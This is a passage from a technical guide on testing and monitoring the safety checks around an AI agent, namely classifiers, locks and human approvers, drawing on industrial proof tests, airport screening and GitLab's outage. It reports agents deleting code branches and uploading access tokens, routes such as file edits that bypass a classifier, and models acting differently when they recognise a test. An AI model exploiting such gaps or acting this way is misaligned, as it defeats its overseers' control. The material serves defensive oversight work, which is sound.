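| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the first column, adding a third guard makes the site slightly less secure, and six guards are useless. In the last column, each added guard helps or does no harm. Bunn considers the first column less plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't believe that six guards are useless.

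Bunn also described how a larger force can make each guard more effective. Guards are less likely to run away from a fight they expect to win. A traitor who would be a serious threat among five guards matters much less among twenty. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody does a critical task alone. He proposed that the authorities use mock attacks to measure the effect of numbers, although guards who know about an exercise may be more alert than usual.

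Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Security fell when an added guard could cause a failure across the whole force. Shirking wasted effort and made that shared failure worse, while overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. These results follow from the simulation's rules, so they clarify Sagan's argument but do not show how much real guards shirk.

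Adding a check to an approval system makes it safer only if the new check stops more dangerous commands than the old one starts to miss. Suppose an engineer catches half of the dangerous commands. The company adds a classifier that misses 11%, and the engineer relaxes so much that he catches only 5%. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.11 × 0.95, or about 10%, far less than the 50% the engineer missed alone. But if the classifier misses 60% and the engineer then catches 10%, the pair misses 54%. The managers believe they have two checks, but the company is slightly less safe than it was with one.

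Overcompensation can also undo the benefit of a good classifier. A company that trusts its two checks may give the agent a token with wider powers or let it work on live data. The agent may then issue dangerous commands more often, and each may do more harm. The miss rate does not show this, because it is only the share of dangerous commands that get through. The company would also have to track the number and size of its losses.

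Adding a second human approver raises the same problem. If the two approvers see each other's names on a request, each may assume that the other has read it. A company with a two-person rule should have each approver decide alone, and should stop the command if either refuses.

### Making approval work

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human review exists in name only when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to refuse. They recommend letting software carry out low-risk actions alone, requiring a person who is shown the evidence to confirm medium-risk actions, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. The paper is a perspective article with no new measurements, but its advice is consistent with the experiments on alarms and approvals.

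The company should first reduce the number of prompts, preferably by choosing which commands need approval based on their consequences. It could ask for approval whenever a deletion would destroy the only recoverable copy of some data, whether or not the classifier flags it. If the company asked only about flagged commands, the person would never see the dangerous ones that the classifier misses. Asking about everything the classifier allows would include those commands, but the person would have to find them among thousands of harmless ones, and they would be even rarer because the classifier has already removed most of the dangerous commands.

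Combining the day's deletions into one list would also reduce the number of prompts, but an engineer can approve a list of forty volumes as carelessly as a single command. The high rejection rate for plans is not evidence that people notice one bad line in a long plan. The list should therefore leave out every volume that the company can easily restore.

Each prompt should also show what the command would do. An engineer who sees only "Delete volume orders-old?" may assume from the name that the volume is no longer needed. A better prompt would show that the billing program last read the volume on 30 September and that no other copy exists. Reports of a command's effects helped the approving model in Wu and colleagues' tests, and they may help people too, though not necessarily to the same extent. The facts need to come from the storage system, because an agent that has mistaken live data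 for test data will repeat the mistake in its summary.

Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. An engineer who has to explain why nobody needs the volume can't approve its deletion by reflex unless he starts pasting in the same explanation each time. Writing these explanations takes too long for forty deletions a day but is reasonable for a few a week.

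The engineer should answer before seeing the classifier's verdict, so as not to defer to it. If the message says that the classifier has approved the deletion, the engineer's approval adds little. The system can show the classifier's verdict and reasons afterwards, and hold the command if the engineer and the classifier disagree. It should also hold the command if the engineer doesn't reply, since the engineer may be asleep.

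If these changes left two prompts a week, or about a hundred a year, and all ten dangerous deletions were among them, the engineer would see a dangerous command in one prompt out of ten instead of one out of 1,460. That is still rare enough that untrained people in the search experiments can miss 40% or more of the targets. But the engineer would have much less to search for, because the prompt would show the fact that makes the deletion dangerous.

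## Testing checks with proof tests and seeded dangerous actions

A company that redesigns its approval prompts still doesn't know whether its engineer would stop a bad deletion. It can find out by waiting for a real one or by staging a harmless imitation. Plant technicians test switches and valves this way in proof tests, and airports test their staff this way with seeded tests. A poorly designed test can make a useless check look reliable.

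### From the float to the valve

The invented fuel tank has a float switch, a controller and a valve on the filling line. A technician who tests the whole trip works through five steps:

1. **Announce the test.** The technician tells the control room which trip will be unavailable and for how long, and someone watches the tank's level in the meantime. If the trip would also stop equipment that has to keep running, the technician bypasses that output and logs the bypass.
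2. **Create the condition.** With the tank half empty and fuel flowing in, the technician lifts the float.
3. **Confirm the end effect.** The valve has to close fully and in time, and the flow has to stop. A lamp on the controller proves neither.
4. **Restore the equipment.** The technician lowers the float, removes any jumper, reopens the valve and ends the bypass.
5. **Verify the restoration.** A second person inspects the switch and compares the bypass log with the equipment.

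The most realistic test would be to fill the tank until the fuel reached the float. But if the trip had failed, the test could cause the spill the trip was meant to prevent. Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016) note in *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* that upsetting a process on purpose is often impractical or even dangerous. The technician therefore usually simulates a high fuel level, and should do so as close to the source as possible, by lifting the float instead of pressing a button that imitates its signal.

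*Proof testing*, a post on an instrumentation forum, recommends setting pass criteria in advance and testing under the conditions expected at a real trip. If the design allows a valve ten seconds to close, a technician with that limit on the test sheet is less likely to accept one that takes forty.

The last step is easy to get wrong. At Buncefield, technicians could leave the high-level switch disabled after it had passed its test, and repeating the test would not have revealed this. To detect it, someone had to look at the position of the test lever and its padlock.

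### What a passed test leaves unknown

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* lists several reasons why a proof test may miss failures. A test would destroy some parts, such as the canisters of powder that smother an explosion. Testing others would expose workers to high pressure or toxic materials. The method may also be too crude to find a failure in one of several redundant channels. For example, if a tank has two float switches and the technician lifts both floats together, the valve will close even if one switch has failed.

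Valves are especially hard to test fully. According to Gabriel and colleagues, a regular test often involves inspecting the outside of the valve and moving it, without taking it apart or checking for leaks, so a valve that closes but still leaks can pass. Finding every hidden failure may require overhauling the valve in a workshop or replacing it, typically every 15 to 20 years.

If closing a valve completely would stop production, staff can move it part of the way and back to check that it isn't stuck. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives illustrative figures for a valve that gets a full test only every four years. Adding a partial test every three months lowers its average probability of failure on demand from 0.032 to 0.015, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because they cannot detect some kinds of failure.

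The share of hidden failures that a proof test finds can also be a misleading measure of quality. The safety consultancy exida gives the example of a hypothetical device with 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. Its self-monitoring detects 10 of them, and the proof test finds 72 of the other 90 (80%), leaving 18 undetected. In a similar device with better self-monitoring, the monitoring detects 90. The same proof test finds only 2 of the other 10 (20%), but this leaves only 8 undetected. A buyer should compare the number of failures that neither method detects.

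Even imperfect tests find many failures. Willis Towers Watson's *How to ensure critical element dependability?* cites a British study of the emergency shutdown valves on offshore risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed. About 180 of these valves failed in the seven years to March 2014, and two thirds of them failed during tests.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted a fictional item. If it had, the screener inspects the bag's image again without that item. If it hadn't, staff examine the bag further. The system also records the fictional items that screeners miss.

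Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Those who scored better on fictional items also did better in the covert tests, with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item for each standard deviation increase in score.

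The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find. Screeners detected a larger share of the fictional items than of the real ones, probably in part because some of the images look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes fictional items that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle among neatly packed belongings. Screeners in that study considered about a third of the images unrealistic.

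A score must also be based on many events. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 events per screener were enough for a rough comparison while the images remained challenging. They recommend a stricter standard for scores that can affect someone's job, which took about 210 events on average to meet. As average scores rose, more screeners came close to the maximum, and it became harder to tell them apart by score. By the last half-year, even the rough comparison required 189 events.

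Whether projection makes screeners better at finding real threats is less certain. It should help, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common and when they get feedback. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* claims greater vigilance as a benefit, but QinetiQ supplies the images for the British programme. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the rise in scores at the airport they studied reflected better skills or familiarity with the images. The airport also aimed to put fictional items in only 2.9% of bags. In the laboratory searches with X-ray images, people missed nearly half of the targets when targets appeared at a similar rate.

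Projection can create a false sense of safety. If a screener flags a suspicious object and the system reports that it inserted nothing, the screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is harmless. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend adding frequent covert tests, which also cover manual searches and pat-downs.

A company could insert fictional deletions among its approval prompts in the same way, but it would have trouble grading individual engineers. If an engineer gets 100 prompts a year and 3% are fictional, collecting 100 responses to fictional prompts would take more than thirty years. The company could measure engineers as a group by pooling their results, as Anthropic did when it showed one dangerous prompt to each of 1,053 testers, but it would learn almost nothing about any one engineer.

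### Dangerous commands for an agent

The same steps work for the invented company's agent. The first is to choose dangerous commands, and the best source is the company's own record of mistakes and near misses. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, which includes deleting code branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and attempting to change the structure of a live database. The invented company could write a case like "orders-old", in which a vague request leads to the deletion of a volume that a program reads only once a month. The company also needs harmless cases, because a classifier that blocks everything would pass a test with only dangerous cases.

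The command should target a disposable copy. The company creates a volume filled with invented orders, in a separate account, with a token that works only there. If every check fails, the company loses nothing of value. The volume's name must not contain the word "test", because deleting a test volume is harmless and the classifier would correctly allow it. The company should keep the list of dummy volumes where neither the agent nor the classifier can read it.

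Next, the command has to take the same path as a live command. Sending it straight to the classifier tests the model but not the program that forwards commands and acts on the answer. Programmers often replace the model with prepared answers in automated tests. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) points out that this tests the code around the model but none of the model's decisions.

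Asking the agent to do something dangerous is an unreliable way to test the checks behind it, because the agent may refuse or find a safer method. In Dhuri's experiments, agents tempted by forbidden shortcuts attempted them in only five of the 90 steps behind the gate, so the gate had nothing to stop in the other 85. The company can instead insert a dangerous command into an otherwise ordinary session, at the point where the agent's own commands leave its software, so that the classifier receives the command along with a realistic conversation. Apollo Research similarly inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions.

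The company needs a test case for every way the agent could cause a given harm. An agent might delete data with a typed command, a direct request to the storage service or an edit to a file. A test that used only typed commands would miss the file edits that skip Claude Code's classifier.

Finally, the tester checks the storage system to see whether the dummy volume still exists. Like the lamp on the plant's controller, a log entry that reads "blocked" is not proof, because the deletion may have gone ahead anyway. TechInformed's *AI agents need security tests based on actions not answers* describes AgentCanary, a research project from June 2026 that similarly measures an agent's safety by what the agent does and leaves behind, including changes to files, memory and the state of the system.

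### One layer at a time

If the classifier and the lock are both on, a blocked command shows only that at least one of them works. The company can test each check separately by switching off the other for the dummy volume only, so that live volumes stay protected.

| Test | Classifier | Lock | Command | Result if the checks work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | On | Off for the dummy | Delete a dummy that looks like live data | The classifier blocks it |
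| Lock alone | Off for the dummy | On | Delete a dummy that a program is using | The lock refuses it |
| Both together | On | On | Delete a dummy that looks live and is in use | The classifier blocks it |
| Harmless command | On | On | Delete an unused dummy that the user has named | The deletion runs |

The combined test is needed because checks can affect each other. Adding the second stage of Anthropic's classifier raised its miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, so testing only the first stage would have made the system look much safer than it was. A combined test at a busy hour can also show whether an overload disables both checks at once.

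But the combined test can't confirm that the tester switched the lock back on, because the classifier blocks the command before it reaches the lock. To check that, the tester can use a command that the classifier should allow and the lock should refuse. For example, the user names a dummy volume and explicitly asks the agent to delete it while a program is still reading it. The classifier should allow the command because the user clearly requested it, so only the lock can prevent the deletion.

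The reverse case tests the classifier. If the dummy holds the only copy of some data but nothing is using it, the lock will allow the deletion and only the classifier can stop it. With these two commands, the company can test each check without switching off the other, so nobody has to remember to switch a check back on. The method doesn't work for two classifiers that are supposed to block the same commands. The tester then has to switch one off, preferably with a bypass that expires after a few minutes.

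### Restoring from backup

A backup is tested by restoring data from it. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) shows how many copies can fail when nobody tries this. Late that evening, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to fix a problem with copying data from the main database server to a second one. He meant to empty the data directory on the second server but emptied the one on the main server. He noticed within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone. GitLab was supposed to have several ways to recover the data.

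| Copy | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| Daily export of the database to cloud storage | The storage was empty |
| Snapshots of whole disks | Not switched on for the database servers |
| Second database server | Engineers had already wiped it during the repair |
| Daily snapshot for the test environment | Usable, but almost 24 hours old |
| Extra snapshot that an engineer had taken for an experiment | Usable, and six hours old |

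The daily export had failed because it used version 9.2 of the database software while the database ran version 9.6. The export program stopped with an error each time, and the system sent an email about it. The receiving server rejected these emails because they lacked the authentication it required, so the backup failure went unnoticed.

GitLab had left the disk snapshots off because it assumed its other backups were sufficient. Nobody was responsible for testing the export, so it wasn't tested regularly. The snapshots that worked were the kind staff loaded into the test environment every day, which in effect tested restoration daily.

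By chance, the extra snapshot saved GitLab about 18 hours of data. Copying it back took around 18 hours because the test environment used slow disks. GitLab removed webhooks, the settings that send automatic messages to other programs, from test copies, so staff had to recover them separately. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of database changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The projects' code was stored elsewhere and survived.

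Trying to restore the daily export would have exposed its failure immediately. But if GitLab had let its staff choose which copy to restore, they could have used the test environment's snapshot and recorded a pass. Each backup method therefore needs its own test, just as each safety check does.

A good test for the invented company assumes that the original volume and the account that held it are gone. An engineer who did not set up the backup restores it to a separate machine, using only the written instructions. The engineer then runs the billing program on the restored data, compares the number of records with the original count, finds the newest record, and notes how long everything took. After its loss, GitLab planned automated restoration tests, hourly snapshots, and a named owner for data durability.

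### How many tests are enough

A few test commands can show whether a check is out of service. The lock should refuse every deletion of a volume in use, so one failure is enough to raise the alarm. A working classifier sometimes misses a dangerous command, so one failure may be an ordinary miss. If its miss rate is 11% and its misses are independent, the chance of two in a row is about 1.2% (0.11 × 0.11). The company should run this test with commands that the classifier has always blocked before.

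Estimating the miss rate takes far more tests. Suppose the true rate is p and the company runs n independent tests. The chance that the classifier blocks every command is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

| Tests without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
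| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Thirty tests without a miss are compatible with a classifier that lets through nearly one dangerous command in ten. Testers who want 99% confidence need about 50% more tests. If one command gets through, the company needs 473 tests instead of 299 to support the limit of 1%. It can't avoid the extra tests by fixing the fault and rerunning the same commands, because those commands are no longer a fair sample of what the classifier might miss.

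When there are several misses, an interval is more informative than a single limit. Anthropic's classifier missed 9 of 52 real dangerous actions, so the observed rate p is 0.173. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, uses z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.196 ± 0.102

The true miss rate could therefore be between about 9.4% and 29.7%. Halving that range would take about 200 actions. With only 52 actions, the company could not tell whether a new version that missed five was really better than the one that missed nine.

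All these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real dangerous commands. If 299 tests consist of ten commands repeated with different file names, they provide little more evidence than ten tests. Testing with fifty incidents from a company's own log may measure its risk better than testing with a thousand invented attacks.

### When to test

A company should test its checks after every change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the configuration. NHIMG's *AI agent guardrails need proof not just policy to be trusted*, from an industry website, warns that a control that passed yesterday can fail silently after a minor update. In an example from Red Hat, an update passes all its automated tests, but the agent then starts searching the web whenever a user types "Hello".

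The number of commands to test can depend on what changed. After any update, the company can send one dangerous command through each route and check that both the classifier and the lock respond, which takes minutes. A new classifier model or prompt needs the full set of several hundred commands, because the old version's results may no longer apply. Software can run these overnight at little cost. Airport screeners can't be tested as heavily because they can inspect only so many bags.

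The company still needs scheduled tests to catch failures that can't be traced to a known change, and should run them at varying times, including the busiest hour. A restoration takes longer, but the company could practise restoring a different volume each month.

### When test cases do not resemble real danger

A high score may show only that the test was easy. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest fictional items when the average detection rate approaches 90%, and the same advice would suit a set of test commands. A company that does this also needs to keep some old commands so it can tell whether a lower score comes from a worse classifier or a harder test.

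Developers can also tailor a check too closely to the cases used to test it. When Apollo Research tested Claude Code's classifier, it gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and kept another secret to test the improved classifier. According to Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A company should therefore rerun the cases a check used to pass as well as those it failed. Anthropic cautions that the resulting miss rate of 7% applies to these deliberately malicious attacks, not to real traffic.

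### When the check or the agent recognises a test

An X-ray screener may spot a fictional weapon because its image looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that such images could make threat image projection less effective, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. An AI model may similarly notice that a volume contains obviously invented customers or that a session has no history. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that a model may behave well under one kind of oversight but not another. They also recommend testing whole sessions, because risk can build up over many steps that each look harmless.

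This is a serious problem for a test of the agent's own judgement. It matters less for a test of the checks behind the agent, because the tester inserts the dangerous command whatever the agent would have chosen. It doesn't matter for the lock, which only looks up whether a volume is in use. The company can find out whether the classifier reacts to signs of a test by running the same command twice, once with an obviously artificial volume and once with a convincing copy of a real one. If the classifier's outputs differ consistently across many such pairs, the earlier results with artificial volumes are unreliable.

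### When a live test goes wrong

A realistic test can cause damage if its script targets a live volume by mistake, much as GitLab's engineer was working on the wrong server. After the loss, GitLab planned to change the text its servers display so that engineers could more easily tell which one they were using. A test script should identify the dummy by its unique number, since names are easy to confuse, and stop if that number isn't on the list of dummies.

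The test must be safe even if the check being tested fails. If the token used in the test can also delete live volumes, a failed classifier and one wrong number could destroy real data. Crane wrongly believed that his token could only manage web addresses. Before the first test, the company should create another dummy outside the token's supposed limits and try to delete it with the token. If the deletion succeeds, the token is too powerful for the test.

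Some irreversible actions can't be tested on a disposable copy. The company can instead send a test email to an address it controls, or move one cent between two of its own accounts. But the classifier may correctly classify these actions as harmless if it can identify the recipient, so the company needs addresses and accounts that look like a stranger's. If it can't arrange that safely, it can let the command pass through all the checks and have a separate program discard it at the last step. For a payment, this leaves the final connection to the bank untested, and the company should record that gap with the test result.

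## Monitoring checks in service and acting when one is lost

A test shows only that a check worked when it was tested. If the invented company's classifier stops responding an hour later, commands can pass without review until the next test. Continuous monitoring can shorten that period to minutes. But it detects only the failures its designers anticipated, and it helps only if someone acts on the result.

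### Self-diagnosis and comparison

Equipment can detect some of its own faults. The fuel tank's controller holds the filling valve open with a current. Once an hour, it can cut that current for a few thousandths of a second, too briefly for the valve to move, and confirm that the current stopped. This test would reveal an output stuck on, but not a jammed float or a seized valve.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such automatic tests detect:

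diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

Standards for electronic safety systems commonly treat 60% coverage as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high. Detection also has to be quick enough. The chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* counts a fault as detected only if a safety mechanism finds it within a prescribed time.

Another method is to compare redundant parts. The readings of two level gauges on one tank should rise together during a delivery, so a growing difference means one gauge is wrong. But two float switches both signal "not high" nearly every day, whether they work or not. A designer can replace a switch with a gauge that triggers the trip at a set level, because the gauge's reading changes with every delivery.

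The company can have its classifier return a risk score from 0 to 100 as well as "allow" or "block". A working classifier gives different scores to different harmless commands. If every command suddenly scores 3, something has probably broken. Comparing two classifiers' scores can also reveal a change in one of them, but not a fault that affects both in the same way.

### The latent-fault metric

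The car industry measures how well a design exposes hidden failures. In its standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, a fault is latent if it can cause harm only together with another fault, and neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it within a set time. ISO (2011) devotes an annex to the resulting metric:

latent-fault metric = 1 − latent ÷ (all − single-point)

Each term is a failure rate summed over the safety-related hardware. "Single-point" here covers every fault that can violate the safety goal on its own, including those that a safety mechanism fails to catch. The required score depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which rises from A to D as the danger increases.

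| Level | Minimum latent-fault metric |
|---|---|
| ASIL A | None |
| ASIL B | 60% (recommended) |
| ASIL C | 80% |
| ASIL D | 90% |

Suppose a steering controller has 1,000 failures per billion hours. Ten are single-point and 60 are latent. Safety mechanisms detect another 430, and the remaining 500 are harmless. The score is 1 − 60/990, or 94%, which is enough for level D.

The harmless failures raise that score. Systems Synapse, an engineering website, gives a formula that leaves them out of the denominator, and the same controller would score only 88% by it. A percentage can also be high when there are many hidden failures, so the standard separately limits the rate of dangerous failures. Texas Instruments reports both figures in its safety worksheets for chips.

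The metric covers only random hardware failures, so hardware could score perfectly while running a classifier with a faulty prompt. The company can still use the method by listing the ways each check can fail and marking those that would go undetected.

### Heartbeats and verdict records

A heartbeat is a message that a check sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. A separate monitor raises an alarm when the messages stop. If the classifier sends one every minute and the monitor allows three to go missing, the company learns that the classifier has stopped within about three minutes. Its agent deletes a volume every 36 minutes on average, so the company would often discover an outage before any command passed unreviewed.

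A program can send heartbeats without doing its job. During the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed every process running while the alarm program was frozen. The classifier should therefore send its heartbeat only after it has returned "block" for a test command known to be dangerous.

*A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug*, a developer's account of a failed check, describes a scanner that searched code for passwords and confidential text before each change was final. A helper program supplied the search patterns. When the helper failed, the scanner received an empty list, found no matches and let the change through. A warning appeared on screen, but nobody read it. The helper failed only with some of the three Python versions on the machine, so the check worked in ordinary sessions.

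The developer rebuilt the scanner so that a change goes through only after an explicit success message. A separate "doctor" command now checks the settings, the patterns and the installation at the start of each working day, so a broken scanner should go unnoticed for no more than one working day.

A heartbeat shows that the classifier is running, but not that every command reaches it. To check that, the company needs a record of each check's verdict on every deletion and whether the deletion went ahead. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends recording both decisions and outcomes when agents do cybersecurity work. The company should start from the storage service's own log and look for each check's verdict on every deletion listed there, because a deletion by an unexpected route may appear only in that log.

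Routes that bypass safety checks are easy to create. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer. Checks on tools run only where a developer has attached them. A second agent with an unchecked tool could therefore delete a volume without any check on the deletion.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) proposes a similar record for robots and vehicles. The system would authorise an action only when every required check passes, and would record the evidence for that decision. Under the paper's definition, an authorisation without sufficient evidence is a silent failure even if the action does no harm. By that standard, the company had about 280 failures in the week its classifier timed out. The paper's author runs a start-up, and the paper is a literature review that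 does not test the proposal.

No single signal covers every failure of the classifier:

| Failure | Heartbeat with a test command | Verdict record | Rate of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service stops replying | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it slowly |
| A new tool avoids the classifier | Misses it | Reveals it | Usually misses it |
| The classifier allows everything | Reveals it | Misses it | Reveals it slowly |
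| The forwarding program ignores "block" | Misses it | Reveals it when a blocked deletion runs | Misses it |

### Reading silence

The rate of blocks is useful when a check normally blocks something every few days. Anthropic reports that about 10% of agent sessions at its customer Gusto include at least one denial by the classifier. If sessions are independent, the chance of n sessions in a row without a denial is 0.9^n. For 44 sessions:

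0.9^44 = 0.0097

A working classifier has less than a 1% chance of staying silent throughout a given set of 44 sessions. If a classifier is silent for that long, someone should suspect that it has failed and send it a test command.

But if a company watches continuously, such a run will eventually happen by chance. With a working classifier, the first run of 44 quiet sessions would come after about 1,020 sessions on average, which at 20 sessions a day means a false alarm roughly every seven weeks. Waiting for 88 quiet sessions would make false alarms about a hundred times rarer, but the company would then need at least four days instead of two to notice a dead classifier. Sending a test command takes almost no effort, so the shorter limit is probably better.

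Sessions are not independent. A team that spends a week writing documentation may trigger no denials, so the company should compare similar kinds of work. Waiting for a run of sessions without denials is also a poor way to detect a partial failure. If half the sessions start to avoid the classifier and the denial rate falls to 5%, a given run of 44 sessions has only a 10% chance of containing no denials. Counting the sessions with a denial works better. If the classifier is working normally, we would expect about 40 in 400 sessions, and chance alone would rarely reduce that to 20.

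The invented company would wait longer because its classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless deletions and dangerous ones are rare. Counting only false blocks, it would need about 1,150 deletions without a block, or four weeks of work, before the lack of blocks was as suspicious as it was in Gusto's 44 sessions.

The method is useless for a check that acts about once a year. A working check of this kind has a 37% chance of doing nothing in a given year, and the company would have to wait 4.6 years for the chance of unbroken silence to fall to 1%. The lock and the float switch need heartbeats or tests instead. With a daily seeded test, a single day of silence would suggest that the check had failed.

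### Fort Totten

The Washington Metro had several ways to discover that its protection against collisions had failed, but none led to a repair. The system divided the track into sections and sent an electrical signal through the rails of each one. A train's wheels diverted the signal from a receiver, and the system treated the section as occupied when the signal was lost. A dead transmitter had the same effect, so many faults stopped trains safely.

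On 22 June 2009, the control system registered a section of track near Fort Totten station as empty while a train stood in it, and commanded the following train to run at 55 mph. The operator applied the emergency brake when she saw the stopped train, but it was too late to prevent a collision that killed her and eight passengers.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the electronics produced a stray signal that reached the receiver through the equipment rack and resembled the real one. On 17 June, a crew replaced a part of the circuit and raised the transmitter's power. This made the stray signal strong enough to be mistaken for the real one, and over the next five days the section missed almost every train.

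No trains collided during those days because an undetected train normally coasted through the section. It received no speed command there and started to slow down, but the commands returned in the next section. On 22 June, one train entered the section at about 25 mph instead of the permitted 45 and stopped before reaching the next one.

| Chance to notice | What happened |
|---|---|
| The crew's check after the work | The section flickered between "occupied" and "empty". The crew watched two trains and left, without noticing that the first went undetected |
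| A work order for the flickering | Nobody acted on it, and managers reviewed only faults that had an incident ticket |
| A maintenance test soon afterwards | Technicians imitated a train only near one end of the section, where detection still worked |
| Alarms in the control room | The software deleted them after a minute if nobody responded |
| A program that searched the records for undetected trains | Engineers had recommended running it monthly, but no records showed that anyone did |

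The control room received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. The NTSB concluded that this frequency would have desensitized the controllers to the alarms. About 100 of the system's 3,000 track circuits caused most of the alarms, so repairing those 100 would have prevented most of them.

The search program was created because of two near-collisions in 2005, when another section stopped detecting trains and the operators of the following trains braked in time. The program relied on the fact that a train cannot leave one section within three seconds of entering the next. If the records showed that one had, the first section had probably stopped detecting the train while it was still there.

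A monthly run of the program would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling in the last five days before the collision. But regular runs should have revealed the wider problem. A circuit on the opposite track had repeatedly failed to detect trains since December 2007, and after the collision the Metro found 82 circuits with stray signals that could keep a train from being detected.

The maintenance test had also been inadequate since 2005. After the near-collisions, the Metro issued a bulletin telling technicians to simulate a train in the middle of the section too, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew of it, and the official test form had no box for the middle position. The NTSB concluded that a proper test on 17 June or the next day would have exposed the fault.

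Staff gave faults that stopped trains priority over faults that let them through, which made this fault easier to overlook. A supervisor told investigators, "The mentality now is move trains." In the five days before the collision, staff completed nine repair orders, most of them for faults that kept controllers from setting routes.

After the collision, engineers began reviewing the program's results twice a day, seven days a week. The Metro also started work on faster alerts and considered using them to stop trains automatically, which would have required much more design and testing.

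### When the reviewer does not answer

At Fort Totten, trains kept running during the time when people could have investigated. A company whose classifier times out must also choose whether to keep its system running or stop it. OpenAI advises that agents doing authorised security work should fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. Developers who build their own agents with OpenAI's tools have to add this behaviour themselves.

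OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can have a second model review its actions. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, an independent blog post, reports that a time-out or a reply without a verdict counts as a refusal, and the decision passes to the user. Until April 2026, users saw the same message for a time-out and a refusal, so someone with a slow network might waste an hour looking for a mistake in their rules. The record should therefore distinguish "blocked" from "no answer".

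The company can estimate the cost of failing closed. If the classifier is down 2% of the time, a fail-closed design stops about 292 of the agent's 14,600 yearly deletions, which costs $5,840 at an assumed $20 of staff time per stop. Of the ten dangerous commands a year, an average of 0.2 would arrive during an outage. The benefit of stopping them depends on what other safeguards come after the classifier.

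| Protection behind the classifier | Losses a year if the classifier fails open | Loss above which failing closed pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | About $29,000 |
| A lock that fails independently, 2% of the time | 0.004 | About $1.5 million |
| A lock that is down for half of the classifier's outages | 0.1 | About $58,000 |

These figures ignore dangerous commands that get through on a second attempt, but they show how much it matters whether the two checks fail together. A company that trusts its lock might reasonably let the classifier fail open. But if a fault the company hasn't discovered disables both, that decision becomes about 25 times as harmful.

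False stops also encourage people to bypass the check. If frustrated engineers switch the classifier off and forget it for one extra week a year, they roughly double its time out of service, and failing closed no longer helps. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* argues that a check's false-alarm rate matters as much for security as its detection rate. When the rebuilt scanner blocked two of the developer's own legitimate changes, the developer recorded a narrow exception instead of switching it off.

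The company can reduce the pressure by queuing stopped deletions until the classifier recovers, since an unused volume can usually wait an hour. But if an agent is revoking a stolen password during an attack, a delay may do more harm than a mistaken revocation. The company should therefore choose fail-open or fail-closed separately for each kind of action.

### Working with a check known to be down

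Operations can sometimes continue before a repair is complete. Airlines can fly with certain equipment out of order under a minimum equipment list, which sets conditions for each item and usually a repair deadline. In the United States, the standard deadlines are 3, 10 and 120 days, though some items have their own deadlines.

Such a permission covers the listed fault but not necessarily its cause. At Madrid in 2008, the list allowed the Spanair aircraft to leave with its probe heater switched off because icing was unlikely. But the relay suspected of causing the heater fault would also have silenced the take-off warning. Before relying on a permission, someone should find out why the item failed and what else the cause could affect.

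Nuclear plants have limits on how long they can operate with safety equipment out of service, called allowed outage times. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard rules for Westinghouse reactors, a plant that loses one of two emergency diesel generators typically has 72 hours to restore it. Within 24 hours, operators must also either confirm that the other generator does not have the same fault or test it. If both generators are out, operators have two hours to restore one. If they miss a deadline, they must shut the reactor down. Individual plants may have different limits.

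The invented company can calculate its own limits. With both checks in normal service, a dangerous command has a 0.26% chance of getting through. At ten such commands a year, that is 0.026 expected losses a year. The table shows how quickly a known outage adds to that risk.

| Known outage | Dangerous commands that get through | Time to add a tenth of the normal yearly risk |
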